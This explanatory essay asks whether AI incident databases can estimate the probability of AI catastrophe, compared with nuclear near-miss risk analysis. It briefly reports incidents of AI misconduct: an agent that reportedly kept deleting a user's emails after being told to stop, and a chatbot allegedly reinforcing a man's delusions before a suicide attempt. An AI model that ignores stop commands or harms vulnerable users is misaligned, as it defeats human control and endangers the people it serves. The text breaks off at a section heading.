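# Can AI incident records be used to estimate the probability of catastrophe?

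## What AI incident databases record, and the question put to them

AI incident databases are public collections of events in which an artificial intelligence system reportedly caused harm or nearly did. The entries include fatal car crashes, invented court citations and fake celebrity advertisements. Researchers and volunteers started the first of these databases around 2018 so that engineers could learn from one another's failures, and the largest now has almost 20,000 entries. A collection that large also interests people who want to know how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a very large number of people or permanently ends human control over the future.

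No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. Analysts can instead count a more common kind of event and use that count to estimate the probability of catastrophe. The result is a frequency-anchored estimate, and the record that supplies the count is its frequency base. Estimates of the risk of nuclear war rely partly on this method. Analysts count false alarms and close calls, then estimate how often one might escalate.

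An argument-driven estimate starts from reasoning about how an event could happen rather than from a count of similar events. Most estimates of AI catastrophe are argument-driven. A forecaster might reason that developers will build systems more capable than people, that some of those systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that people will fail to stop them, and then assign a probability to each step. Another equally well-informed forecaster may reach an overall probability one-tenth as large, and neither has a record of similar events to support their estimate.

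AI incident databases seem to provide the record needed to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Their entries are dated, public and plentiful, and some describe people dying or machines continuing after someone told them to stop. If today's harms were related to catastrophe roughly as false missile warnings are to nuclear war, a count of them would be evidence about catastrophe. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2025) describes a widening divide between people who stress AI's existential risks and people who stress harms that have already occurred. If the comparison held, both groups would want the same data.

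### What the words mean

Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Definitions vary between databases, and Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus as of July 2025. In a slide talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database (AIID), preferred "incidents" to other terms because "accidents" and "failures" leave out intentional harm, "hazards" and "threats" are not events, and "crashes" and "catastrophes" are too specific.

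The word "incident" is narrower in aviation, where it excludes accidents. The AIID's page *Defining an "AI Incident"* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly but an accident if it burns them first. The term "AI incident" covers both kinds of event.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) summarised its definitions of AI incidents and hazards in *Name it to tame it*. An incident requires actual harm to health, property, communities, the environment, human or legally protected rights, or the running of critical infrastructure. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm.

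A near miss is an event that could have led to a specified harm but did not. The harm must be specified because a near miss for one harm may have little bearing on another. If a bank clerk stops a customer from wiring savings to a fraudster, the event is a near miss for the loss of those savings, but it has no obvious bearing on human extinction. The AIID's editors apply a stricter test for what they call near harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) illustrates the test with a malfunctioning robot. If a nearby worker cuts the power in time, the event counts because something outside the system prevented the injury. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the event usually does not count because a built-in safeguard prevented the injury. Nuclear analysts count more kinds of events, including false missile warnings caught by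 the warning system's routine cross-checks, which the AIID's test would probably exclude.

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents combines exposure with how readily people notice and report events and how often harm occurs per unit of use. If entries about chatbots double in a year, chatbots may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may have used them, or newspapers may have begun covering the subject.

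### The public records

McGregor began work on the AIID in late 2018, he recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). The Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits, helped at first. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which he co-founded to run the database, now manages it. Anyone may submit a "report", the database's term for a source document, usually a news article. An editor then checks that the source describes a specific event, that somebody suffered harm or nearly did, and that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If the event already has an entry, the editor adds the report to it. Otherwise, the event gets a new entry with its own number, a title and a description of about 500 characters.

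The editors record public allegations without establishing whether they are true, so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". They normally leave out a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on, and they file a danger that has not yet produced an event separately, as an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives an example from before that category existed. The database had received at least nine reports about Israeli forces' use of facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, and the editors were holding them back until someone documented a misidentification.

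Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database in spring 2026. The database had received 5,866 submissions, including 4,932 from 123 named contributors, who mostly passed on articles they had read. By 21 September, the incident numbers on its home page had reached 1697. The number of live entries is probably a little lower, since editors retire duplicates.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automatic. An OECD expert group started it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of September 2025. A news-intelligence service called Event Registry scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the groups concern AI. A small language model removes groups that look irrelevant, and a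 larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and if the articles disagree with the group's label, the system uses the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary and looks for matching existing entries. The system gathers articles for four days after an event, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry.

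Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) in spring 2026, or 14,530 entries in total. The AIM showed about 18,712 entries at the start of November and about 19,660 in early December, an increase of a little under 30 a day. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AIID added 148 entries from May through July, or fewer than two a day. Both collections rely mainly on news about the same world, so most of the difference must come from how they collect entries and which ones they accept.

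Some of the AIM's extra entries are statements rather than ordinary events. In early December 2026, the OECD monitor's listed hazards included a warning from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction, a speech by the head of the British intelligence service MI6, and Bill Gates's advice to the US Congress. Counting AIM hazards therefore partly means counting people who make the argument-driven case, so the count would be an odd way to check that case.

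The hazard label also doesn't pick out near misses. When bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from paying a fraudster who had sent him AI-generated photographs, the classifier labeled the case an incident, although the man lost nothing. The AIID puts harm and near harm under one heading. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, reviewed an early batch of 100 entries and, according to the AIID, found that 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear. Anyone who wanted only the near misses would have to reread the sources, and for many entries the sources might not have enough detail to tell.

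The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent collection that grew out of an online list kept by Charlie Pownall, a specialist in reputation management. Li and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a sudden event that has become public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. They drew their sample of 499 generative-AI incidents from AIAAIC and the AIID, and left out the AIM, because people review the entries in those two collections by hand. A recent total for AIAAIC is hard to find, but a paper in the *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024* cites entry number 1449, so the numbering had reached at least that point two years ago.

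The AI Incident Tracker at MIT draws its incidents from the AIID, so the two are about the same size. A language-model classifier, which Arcola AI built and runs, labels each incident by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and several other things. It tagged about half of the incidents as intentionally caused, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. MIT treats such patterns as indicative only, because submission to the AIID is voluntary and the classifier still makes mistakes. Even so, the share of deliberate harm is large enough to matter for any comparison with nuclear false alarms, since those are mostly accidents, while a deliberate harm such as voice-cloning fraud involves no loss of control.

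### A catalogue for engineers

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, explained that the AIID was meant to stop companies from repeating mistakes other companies had already made, which happened because nobody kept a common record. One model was the common record kept by airlines, which McGregor partly credits for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The other was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, a public catalogue that gives every known software security flaw its own number so that people can refer to it. That list had 141,076 entries at the time, and its purpose was to help people look up flaws and fix them.

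Most of the users McGregor had in mind also wanted to look things up. A product manager planning a recommender system for children should be able to find out that YouTube Kids once recommended unsuitable videos. An engineer working on self-driving cars should be able to learn about the camera system in China that shamed a woman for jaywalking after detecting her picture on the side of a bus. One case is enough for either purpose. McGregor also mentioned researchers who might want to know whether incidents in policing were becoming more frequent, so the plan did include some questions about rates. But the database had no equivalent of the passenger mile, without which nobody could have worked out the 81-fold figure.

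Editors building a catalogue sensibly search where they expect to find cases. In mid-2026 Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, noticed reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries from those three months concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred, since they partly reflect what the editors were researching. The Kosovo entries are useful as history because hardly anyone outside the country had reported these cases, but they could mislead someone estimating a rate because Atherton's search produced the spike.

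### Four entries

Atherton's roundup of the same three months covers a wide mix of incidents. The largest group is scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, followed by political influence operations, with 25. Only 11 entries fall under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse, where a reader would first look for a machine escaping human control, and several of those describe criminals using AI as a tool.

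Incident 1569 records an allegation that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered through its chatbot, ChatGPT, reinforced a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide in March 2025.

Incident 1542 concerns an agent, an AI system that takes actions with tools as well as producing text. In February 2026, an agent running on the OpenClaw software reportedly tried to delete Summer Yue's emails and continued despite her commands to stop. Yue is a director at Meta working on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

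In incident 1546, Google's automated earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the February 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey, and millions of people did not get the urgent warning.

Incident 1482 is a case of human misuse. In March 2026 someone reportedly used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a Washington man's daughter and extort $13,000.

A nuclear analyst who counts a false missile warning can name the war it might have started, but it is hard to name the catastrophe that the extortion call might have become. The earthquake alert comes closer in scale, since many lives can depend on a warning, but a failed alarm does not cause the earthquake. The email entry is the nearest of the four in kind, because a system kept acting after its user told it to stop, but only an inbox was at stake. To estimate a probability from it, an analyst would have to know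 how many inboxes agents handled that year without trouble and how many similar failures never reached a newspaper. The analyst would also need some measure of how far losing an inbox is from losing a civilisation, and a reason to think that the same fault could lead to both. What would have to be true on each of those points for entries like these to count as nuclear near misses do?

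## How nuclear near misses are turned into a probability of war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so people who study nuclear war also lack recent cases to count. They can break the path to war into steps, count how often past events got through the early ones, and estimate the chance that such an event would go on to cause a war. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment and use it for reactors and spacecraft.

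Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford University, explains why a near miss is still evidence about the probability of war. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Hellman, 2021) treats each of the 66 years since 1955 as a coin toss that lands on heads if nuclear war breaks out. Every toss has landed on tails, which leaves the chance of heads very uncertain. But someone who had seen the coin balance on its edge before falling would think heads more likely than someone who knew only the results. Hellman compares the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 to a toss in which the coin balanced on its edge.

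Hellman's engineering example is the supersonic airliner Concorde. No passenger had died in a Concorde crash before July 2000, when a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Tyres had burst and tanks had been punctured before. Concorde's tyres failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a tank. Engineers could have estimated the probabilities of the last two steps, the fire and the crash, from fires on other aircraft.

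### One crisis in fifty years

Hellman first published a calculation of this kind for nuclear war in 2008 and later explained it for students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012). He considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba, to keep the problem manageable.

Hellman found three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have started a major crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. The United States put missiles in Turkey from 1961, which helped cause the crisis of 1962. In the 1980s, President Reagan threatened to blockade Cuba again. Later, American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe angered Russia. Three events in 50 years is a rate of 6% a year. One of the three led to a major crisis, so Hellman estimated that each such event had a one-third chance of doing so. Multiplying the two gives a 2% chance of a major crisis each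 year, or about one every 50 years.

The next step is the use of a nuclear weapon during the crisis. That has never happened, so Hellman turned to what American officials believed in 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even", and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, feared he would not live to see another Saturday night. But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the chance was about 1%, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

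Hellman put the chance that a Cuban crisis leads to nuclear use at 10 to 50%. He discounted Bundy's and Dillon's estimates because neither man knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. Multiplying by the 2% yearly chance of such a crisis gives a 0.2 to 1% chance of nuclear use each year. He then multiplied by another 10 to 50%, the chance that nuclear use escalates to full-scale nuclear war, which gives 0.02 to 0.5% a year. He calls these figures lower bounds because they leave out crises unrelated to Cuba.

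The first two factors come from counting and the last two from judgement, which has a large effect on the result. Replacing Hellman's range with Bundy's 1% lowers the estimated chance of nuclear use to 0.02% a year, a tenth of Hellman's lowest figure. Hellman has a good reason for setting Bundy's estimate aside, but it shows only that the estimate was too low, not by how much. The statements are also imprecise evidence for this step. As Hellman points out, none of them specifically mentions the first use of a nuclear weapon, and they could refer to a conventional war or a full-scale nuclear one.

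The number of near misses cancels out of the counted part of Hellman's estimate. Three events in 50 years, multiplied by one crisis in three events, is one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. If Hellman had found ten events that could have started a crisis, the first factor would have been 20% and the second 10%, and the product would still have been 2%. The counted part therefore rests on a single event, the crisis of 1962, which leaves the rate very uncertain. If crises arrive at random, one in 50 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 0.05% to 11% a year.

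Hellman merged the first two factors in 2021, reasoning that fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias. He also used a rougher method, estimating the risk only to the nearest power of ten. A risk of 10% a year is probably too high, because the world would have had only about one chance in a thousand of getting through 66 years. A risk of 0.1% a year is probably too low, because it implies that current policies could last about 1,000 years. Hellman would expect about 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis in that time, and thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. That leaves 1% a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%.

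The upper limit follows from the record, but the lower limit depends on how dangerous such crises are, the point in dispute. If crises like the one in 1962 happened once every 66 years and were the only route to war, two in three would have to end in war for the risk to be 1% a year. Hellman thinks that lesser crises add to the risk, but leaves estimating how much to later work.

### From false alarms to a launch

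Missile warning systems produce far more events to count. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. The estimate excludes deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches.

The American system has three levels of response, each a conference. When one type of sensor, such as an infrared satellite, picks up a possible attack, operators hold a Missile Display Conference and investigate. If a second type, usually radar, appears to confirm it, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) then has high confidence that the attack is real, it calls a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president, who must decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles can prevent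 a coordinated response.

Barrett and colleagues had figures for 1977 to 1983. Over those seven years there were 999 display conferences, between 43 and 255 a year, and six threat assessment conferences, two in each of three years. About one display conference in 170 therefore escalated to a threat assessment conference. As far as is publicly known, the United States has never held a missile attack conference. Russia had something close to one in January 1995, when its radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket and its leaders considered whether to strike back.

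To connect these alarms to a launch, Barrett and colleagues drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through its possible causes. It shows which events must happen together and which are enough on their own. When relations are calm, a launch requires a second-level alarm, its promotion to the top level and a decision to fire. In a crisis, a low-level alarm can also start the process if operators fail to explain it in time, because commanders may suspect that an enemy has sabotaged or jammed the sensor. A nuclear terrorist attack that looks like a missile strike can be a third trigger, though it contributed little to the results.

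The crisis path depends heavily on how much time leaders have to decide. Barrett and colleagues assume that operators take about 3.5 minutes on average to explain a low-level alarm, and that the chance it is still unexplained after *w* minutes is *e* raised to the power –*w*/3.5. If American leaders have about 20 minutes, as they might with land-based missiles, roughly three alarms in a thousand are still unexplained at the deadline. Russian leaders may have effectively no time if a missile comes from a submarine close to their coast, and almost every alarm would then be unexplained when they must decide.

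Calculating with the tree requires a rate for each event. Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as a Poisson process, which means that they occur independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is *x* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 – *e*^(–*xt*). Rates joined by OR add together, and each AND multiplies a rate by the probability of the further condition. For example, two second-level alarms a year, a 1% chance of promotion and a one-in-three chance of launch would give 2 × 0.01 × 1/3 launches a year, or about one every 150 years.

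Nobody has seen a leader launch because of a false alarm, so that step has no observed frequency. For steps like this, Barrett and colleagues use a formula that turns a run of harmless outcomes into a range of probabilities:

*f*(*p*) = (*n* + 1)(1 – *p*)^*n*

*p* is the unknown chance that the step happens on any one occasion, *n* is the number of occasions on which it could have happened but did not, and *f*(*p*) is how plausible each value of *p* is. The derivation first treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of getting through *n* occasions without the event is (1 – *p*)^*n*, so high values of *p* become less plausible as *n* grows. Multiplying this expression by *n* + 1 makes the total probability equal 1. The average value of *p* is then 1/(*n* + 2).

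The formula gives a small probability if leaders have had many occasions to launch, but with few occasions the result depends mostly on the starting assumption. Barrett and colleagues count one calm-period case in which a leader could have launched, the Norwegian rocket, so *n* is 1 and the average chance of launch is one-third. They found no comparable case in a crisis, so *n* is 0 and the average is one-half, which comes entirely from the starting assumption, not from evidence about leaders. An estimate for an unobserved step towards an AI catastrophe would also start at one-half under this formula.

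| Input to the model | Value | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level alarms, per country | 43 to 255 a year | US counts, 1977–83 |
| Second-level alarms, per country | 0 or 2 a year | US counts, 1977–83 |
| US–Russian crises | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three past events |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The 1962 crisis |
| Promotion of an alarm to the top level | Formula, with *n* = past second-level alarms | No promotions assumed |
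| Launch after a top-level alarm, calm period | Formula, average 1/3 | One case, in 1995 |
| Launch after a top-level alarm, crisis | Formula, average 1/2 | No cases |

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from its range. In the base case, the chance of a mistaken launch averaged 0.02 a year, with a median of 0.009 and a 90% interval from 0.0002 to 0.07, a 350-fold range. They also ran a version in which leaders never believe a false alarm while relations are calm. In that version, the average was 0.01 and the median 0.003, and the interval ran from 0.00001 to 0.05, a 5,000-fold range.

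Barrett and colleagues' base-case median is close to Hellman's 1% a year, but the agreement is weak support for either figure. Hellman's estimate covers every route to nuclear war, while theirs covers only mistaken launches. They also took their crisis rate from Hellman, so the two estimates share an input. Their check against history is easy to pass, because 37 years without a mistaken launch rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual probability above 8%.

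In this model, more false alarms mean more chances of a launch, but every alarm that came to nothing also lowers the estimated chance that the next one will be promoted. A simplified version of the calm-period path, using averages and pooling the two countries, shows that the second effect can nearly cancel the first. At the recorded rate, the two countries would have about 1.7 second-level alarms a year between them, or about 63 in 37 years. With none promoted, the average chance of promotion is 1/65. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65, and then by the one-third chance of launch, gives about 0.009 launches a year. The result is still about 0.009 with ten times as many alarms, and about 0.007 with a tenth as many.

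A hundredfold difference in the number of near misses thus changes the result by less than a third. The result depends mostly on the number of years without a launch and the assumed one-third. Barrett and colleagues noticed this effect in the full model, where it only partly offsets a change in the alarm rate. The count has more influence in the crisis path, but the chance of launch there isn't based on any cases.

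Their treatment of the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident adds another uncertainty. They class it as a top-level alarm when estimating the chance of launch, but their formula for the chance that an alarm is promoted to that level assumes this has never happened. Counting the incident as one promotion would double the average chance of promotion.

### How close the close calls were

Historians who examine individual incidents can try to judge directly how close each one came to war, but they disagree widely. They are in effect estimating the incident's escalation probability, which is the chance that a near miss of that kind leads to catastrophe.

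*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, describes 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. They include a false alarm at NORAD in 1979, caused by a training tape, and one in the Soviet Union in 1983, caused by a technical error. Lewis and colleagues argue that the world was lucky, because several times individuals prevented disaster by using their own judgement, often against protocol.

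In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017) reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945 and rejected the claim that luck had prevented nuclear war. He found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been careful, with rare exceptions, and placed the incidents between "not-so-close" and "very distant".

Part of this dispute is about whether a person who stops an accident counts as luck or as a safeguard. When an officer distrusts a warning and refuses to pass it on, it may be luck that he was on duty, or he may be doing what a trained officer is there to do. The AI Incident Database's test for near harm depends on the same distinction, since its editors normally leave out events that a built-in safeguard stopped. Many nuclear cases would pass that test on Lewis and colleagues' reading but fail it on Tertrais's.

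Even the best-known near miss is hard to assign a probability to. On 27 October 1962, American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Hellman suggests there was around a 25% chance that the torpedo would be used, since one of the two officers wanted to fire. Bennett (2021), in *Historical Case Study*, notes that Arkhipov was reportedly the only one of three senior officers to object at first, and asks whether that makes the odds one in three or whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, cite another account, in which Savitsky lost his temper but the submarine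 never came close to firing.

Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war, perhaps the largest such list at the time, and sorted the possible routes to war into 14 scenarios. They declined to derive a probability because that would require judging how close each incident came to war, which experts disagree about. Two of the three had worked on the 2013 model, so they knew how to calculate a probability.

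Simple arithmetic supports their caution. If each of the 13 Chatham House cases had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear use, the average risk over the 69 years from 1945 to 2014 was nearly 2% a year. If the chance was 0.1% each time, the risk was about 0.02% a year. Replacing the list of 13 with the list of 60 would multiply either result by less than five, while disagreement over how close the cases came to nuclear use can change it a hundredfold. Because none of the 13 cases ended in nuclear use, we can rule out an average chance above about 21% per case with 95% confidence, but any lower figure remains possible, including one close to zero.

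In *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, Edward Toton and James Scouras (2019) raise a different objection, which would apply even if historians agreed about every incident. They argue that the weapons, sensors, crews and commanders on both sides interact in ways that nobody can predict from the parts, so the whole system could fail without an obvious failure in any component. A fault tree would omit such an event because it lists known failures and the ways they combine, and people could not foresee it by counting component failures.

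Toton and Scouras's two main examples are from 1962. In August, a B-52 bomber carrying thermonuclear weapons made a navigational error over Alaska, flew about 1,300 miles off course and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace before a ground controller noticed. In October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a base in California launched a test missile without officials in Washington knowing, while crews nearby were fitting nuclear warheads to other missiles. Toton and Scouras point out that nobody has assessed how likely either event was to lead to war.

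Each example had an identifiable start, one in a navigational error and the other in a local decision to go ahead with a test. They support part of the argument, that a small mistake can have disproportionately large consequences, but neither shows a system failing while its parts worked. Support for that possibility comes mainly from the theory of complex systems, which gives a reason to think that a fault tree misses some of the risk but doesn't indicate how much. Barrett and colleagues similarly warn that their model may underestimate the danger because it omits many ways of failing.

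### Six conditions for counting near misses

These calculations have a common form. In its simplest version,

annual rate of catastrophe = *N* ÷ (*r* × *T*) × *e*

where *N* is the number of near misses on record, *r* is the recording probability (the chance that such an event enters the record), *T* is the exposure in years, and *e* is the escalation probability. Dividing by *r* allows for events that the record missed, and dividing by *T* turns a total into a rate. Each term requires the analyst to know something, and using a rate from the past to estimate the future requires one thing more. That makes six conditions in all, and the nuclear case meets each of them only in part.

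Analysts first need **a defined end event**, or they can't tell which events were near misses for it. Nuclear analysts are well placed here, because a false missile warning is plainly a near miss for a mistaken launch. But they choose different end events. Barrett and colleagues estimate launches caused by false alarms. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, counts any detonation other than a test, including an accident or a terrorist attack. Hellman's own range falls from 0.2–1% to 0.02–0.5% a year when the end event changes from nuclear use to full-scale war. Definitions of a near miss also vary. Bennett counts the Cuban crisis as one context for accidental use, though it contained 12 separate incidents. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes a deeper disagreement among scholars, who tend to assume that nuclear crises share an underlying logic but differ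 over what it is.

The count also needs **records that do not depend on publicity**. NORAD's figures are good in this respect because operators held a conference for each alarm, whether or not it became public. But the figures cover only one country for seven years, and NORAD has not released any like them since the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues had to assume that Soviet and Russian alarms followed the American pattern.

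The lists of historical close calls are much less complete. According to Bennett, most known cases are American partly because the United States has declassified more documents than any other nuclear power. Soviet cases are known from memoirs and American intelligence, and very little is known about close calls in Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The story of the Soviet submarine and its torpedo took 40 years to become public.

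Bennett suggests that a fuller list of near misses would help set a lower bound on the risk. That holds if historians judge each case separately for how close it came to war. But if they infer closeness from the fact that no war followed, as the formula for unobserved steps does, each newly discovered case raises the count and also lowers the estimated chance that a near miss escalates.

**Ordered stages** allow an analyst to measure progress towards the end event. The three warning conferences provide these stages in calm periods, because an alarm normally has to pass through one level to reach the next. The counts show how many alarms did so. The order is less reliable in a crisis, when commanders may treat an unexplained low-level alarm as a sign of attack. Crises themselves have no agreed order. Hellman contrasts crises, which vary by degree, with a reactor's cooling pump, which usually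 either works or has failed. It is often hard to say which of two crises was more dangerous. Civil reactor operators have a numbered scale for grading events, but no similar scale exists for confrontations between nuclear powers.

An analyst also needs **known exposure**. Calendar time is a reasonable measure of exposure for false alarms, because warning systems run day and night, but a poor one for crises, because the danger is so unevenly spread. Hellman estimates that the worst month of 1962 accounted for 0.13% of the nuclear deterrence era but probably more than 10% of its risk. The rate of alarms, and of responses to them, matters most during such periods. The false-alarm figures come from 1977 to 1983, when no comparable crisis took place, so Barrett and colleagues had to rely on assumptions to apply them to crisis conditions.

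Past rates are a guide to future ones only if the system stays fairly stable. Barrett and colleagues applied alarm rates from around 1980 to the whole period from 1975 to 2012, while acknowledging that technology and procedures might have changed. The list of nuclear powers has also changed. In *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the National Academies expect unanticipated nuclear events to become more common as new nuclear states emerge and existing ones expand their arsenals. Bennett thinks future close calls will probably reflect the weaknesses of newer powers, which have small, dispersed arsenals and limited warning systems, more than the American–Soviet standoff that produced most of the known cases. Hellman uses a constant rate anyway, because nobody can predict when the next period of high risk will come.

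Finally, there must be **evidence on the remaining steps** between the near miss and the catastrophe. The National Academies describe the probability of a scenario as a series of conditional probabilities, each of which takes the earlier steps as given. The nuclear calculation therefore needs the chance that a leader would launch given a convincing false alarm during a crisis, which may be very different from the chance in a calm period. The only known case is from a calm period.

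Hellman proposes using other evidence, such as how often deterrence failed before nuclear weapons existed, as it did in 1914, or the results of war games. In 2018 General John Hyten, who then commanded America's nuclear forces, described a game that ended in global nuclear war. However, players know they are in a game, and many of the results are classified. Scouras questions the validity of existing estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis.

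## What counts as one incident, and how much use lies behind the count

To turn near misses into a yearly rate, an analyst needs a count of events and a measure of exposure. Both were fairly easy to define for American missile warnings, where Barrett and colleagues could count warning conferences and divide by years. They are harder to define for AI, because one database entry may describe a single death or thousands of conversations, and outsiders rarely know how often people used the same system without harm.

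### One entry, many cases

Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched two databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to pick out matching entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and estimate how many cases each described. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025, which together described an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

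Six of those 12 entries concerned individual people, three reported safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies, and three summarised wider patterns. Two of the summaries account for almost the whole increase. One drew on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms.

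Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), but many repeated the same story or discussed the subject in general. After removing those, they were left with only three separate cases.

| What the analyst counts | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Estimated cases within those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000- to 55,000-fold |
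| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | nearly 10-fold |
| Separate cases in the AIM | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

Someone using these databases could therefore conclude either that such cases had tripled or that they had grown 55,000-fold. Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower limit on harm, because the true number of cases can't be smaller than the number on record. That is reasonable for the three separate cases, but not for the 77 entries.

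The AIID's editors face the same difficulty when they decide where one incident ends and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database has one entry for the whole affair, though each family's case could count as an incident. It is also unclear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, so an analyst could not easily assign the affair to a year. The editors also count car crashes inconsistently. Some crashes involving the same model of car have separate entries, while a single entry covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

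McGregor and colleagues proposed calling a repeated failure a "variant" if it has the same causes as a known incident, involves the same AI system and produces similar harm. If a facial recognition system at a checkpoint misidentifies a traveller, that is an incident, and each later misidentification by the same system is a variant. McGregor and colleagues also distinguished incidents from "issues", which are dangers that have not yet produced an event. They borrowed this distinction from software security, which separates a flaw in a program from an event in which the flaw exposes somebody's data. The editors plan to align their "issue" category with the OECD's "hazard" category.

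McGregor and colleagues expected text and image generators to produce thousands of unreported incidents, which editors could group as variants under the first of their kind. This suits a catalogue for engineers, who need only one good description of each fault. But it makes the number of incidents a rough count of the different ways AI systems have failed, and an analyst estimating a rate needs the number of times they failed.

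### Copies of the same fault

Splitting every entry into individual cases would not solve the problem, because the nuclear model assumes that events occur independently, and chatbot failures often do not. Millions of people use copies of the same model, and a fault in one copy is present in all of them. Paeth and colleagues mention translation software that repeats the same gender bias for one user after another, and language models whose small chance of inventing facts can affect thousands of people.

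A large count is less informative when many of the incidents share a cause. Suppose a database records 100 failures in a year. If each had a separate cause, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 81 to 122 failures a year. If four faults had each produced 25 failures, there would be only four independent events. The 95% interval would then be about 1.1 to 10 new faults a year, or about 27 to 256 failures at 25 per fault.

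Harmless uses are not independent tests either. A model can answer a million questions safely and still have a fault that only an unusual request triggers. Those answers also guarantee little about the next model, which may have different faults. Faults shared by many copies of a model mainly widen the uncertainty in estimates of everyday harms. They could also make a catastrophe larger, because many copies might fail in the same way at the same time.

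### Harm per conversation

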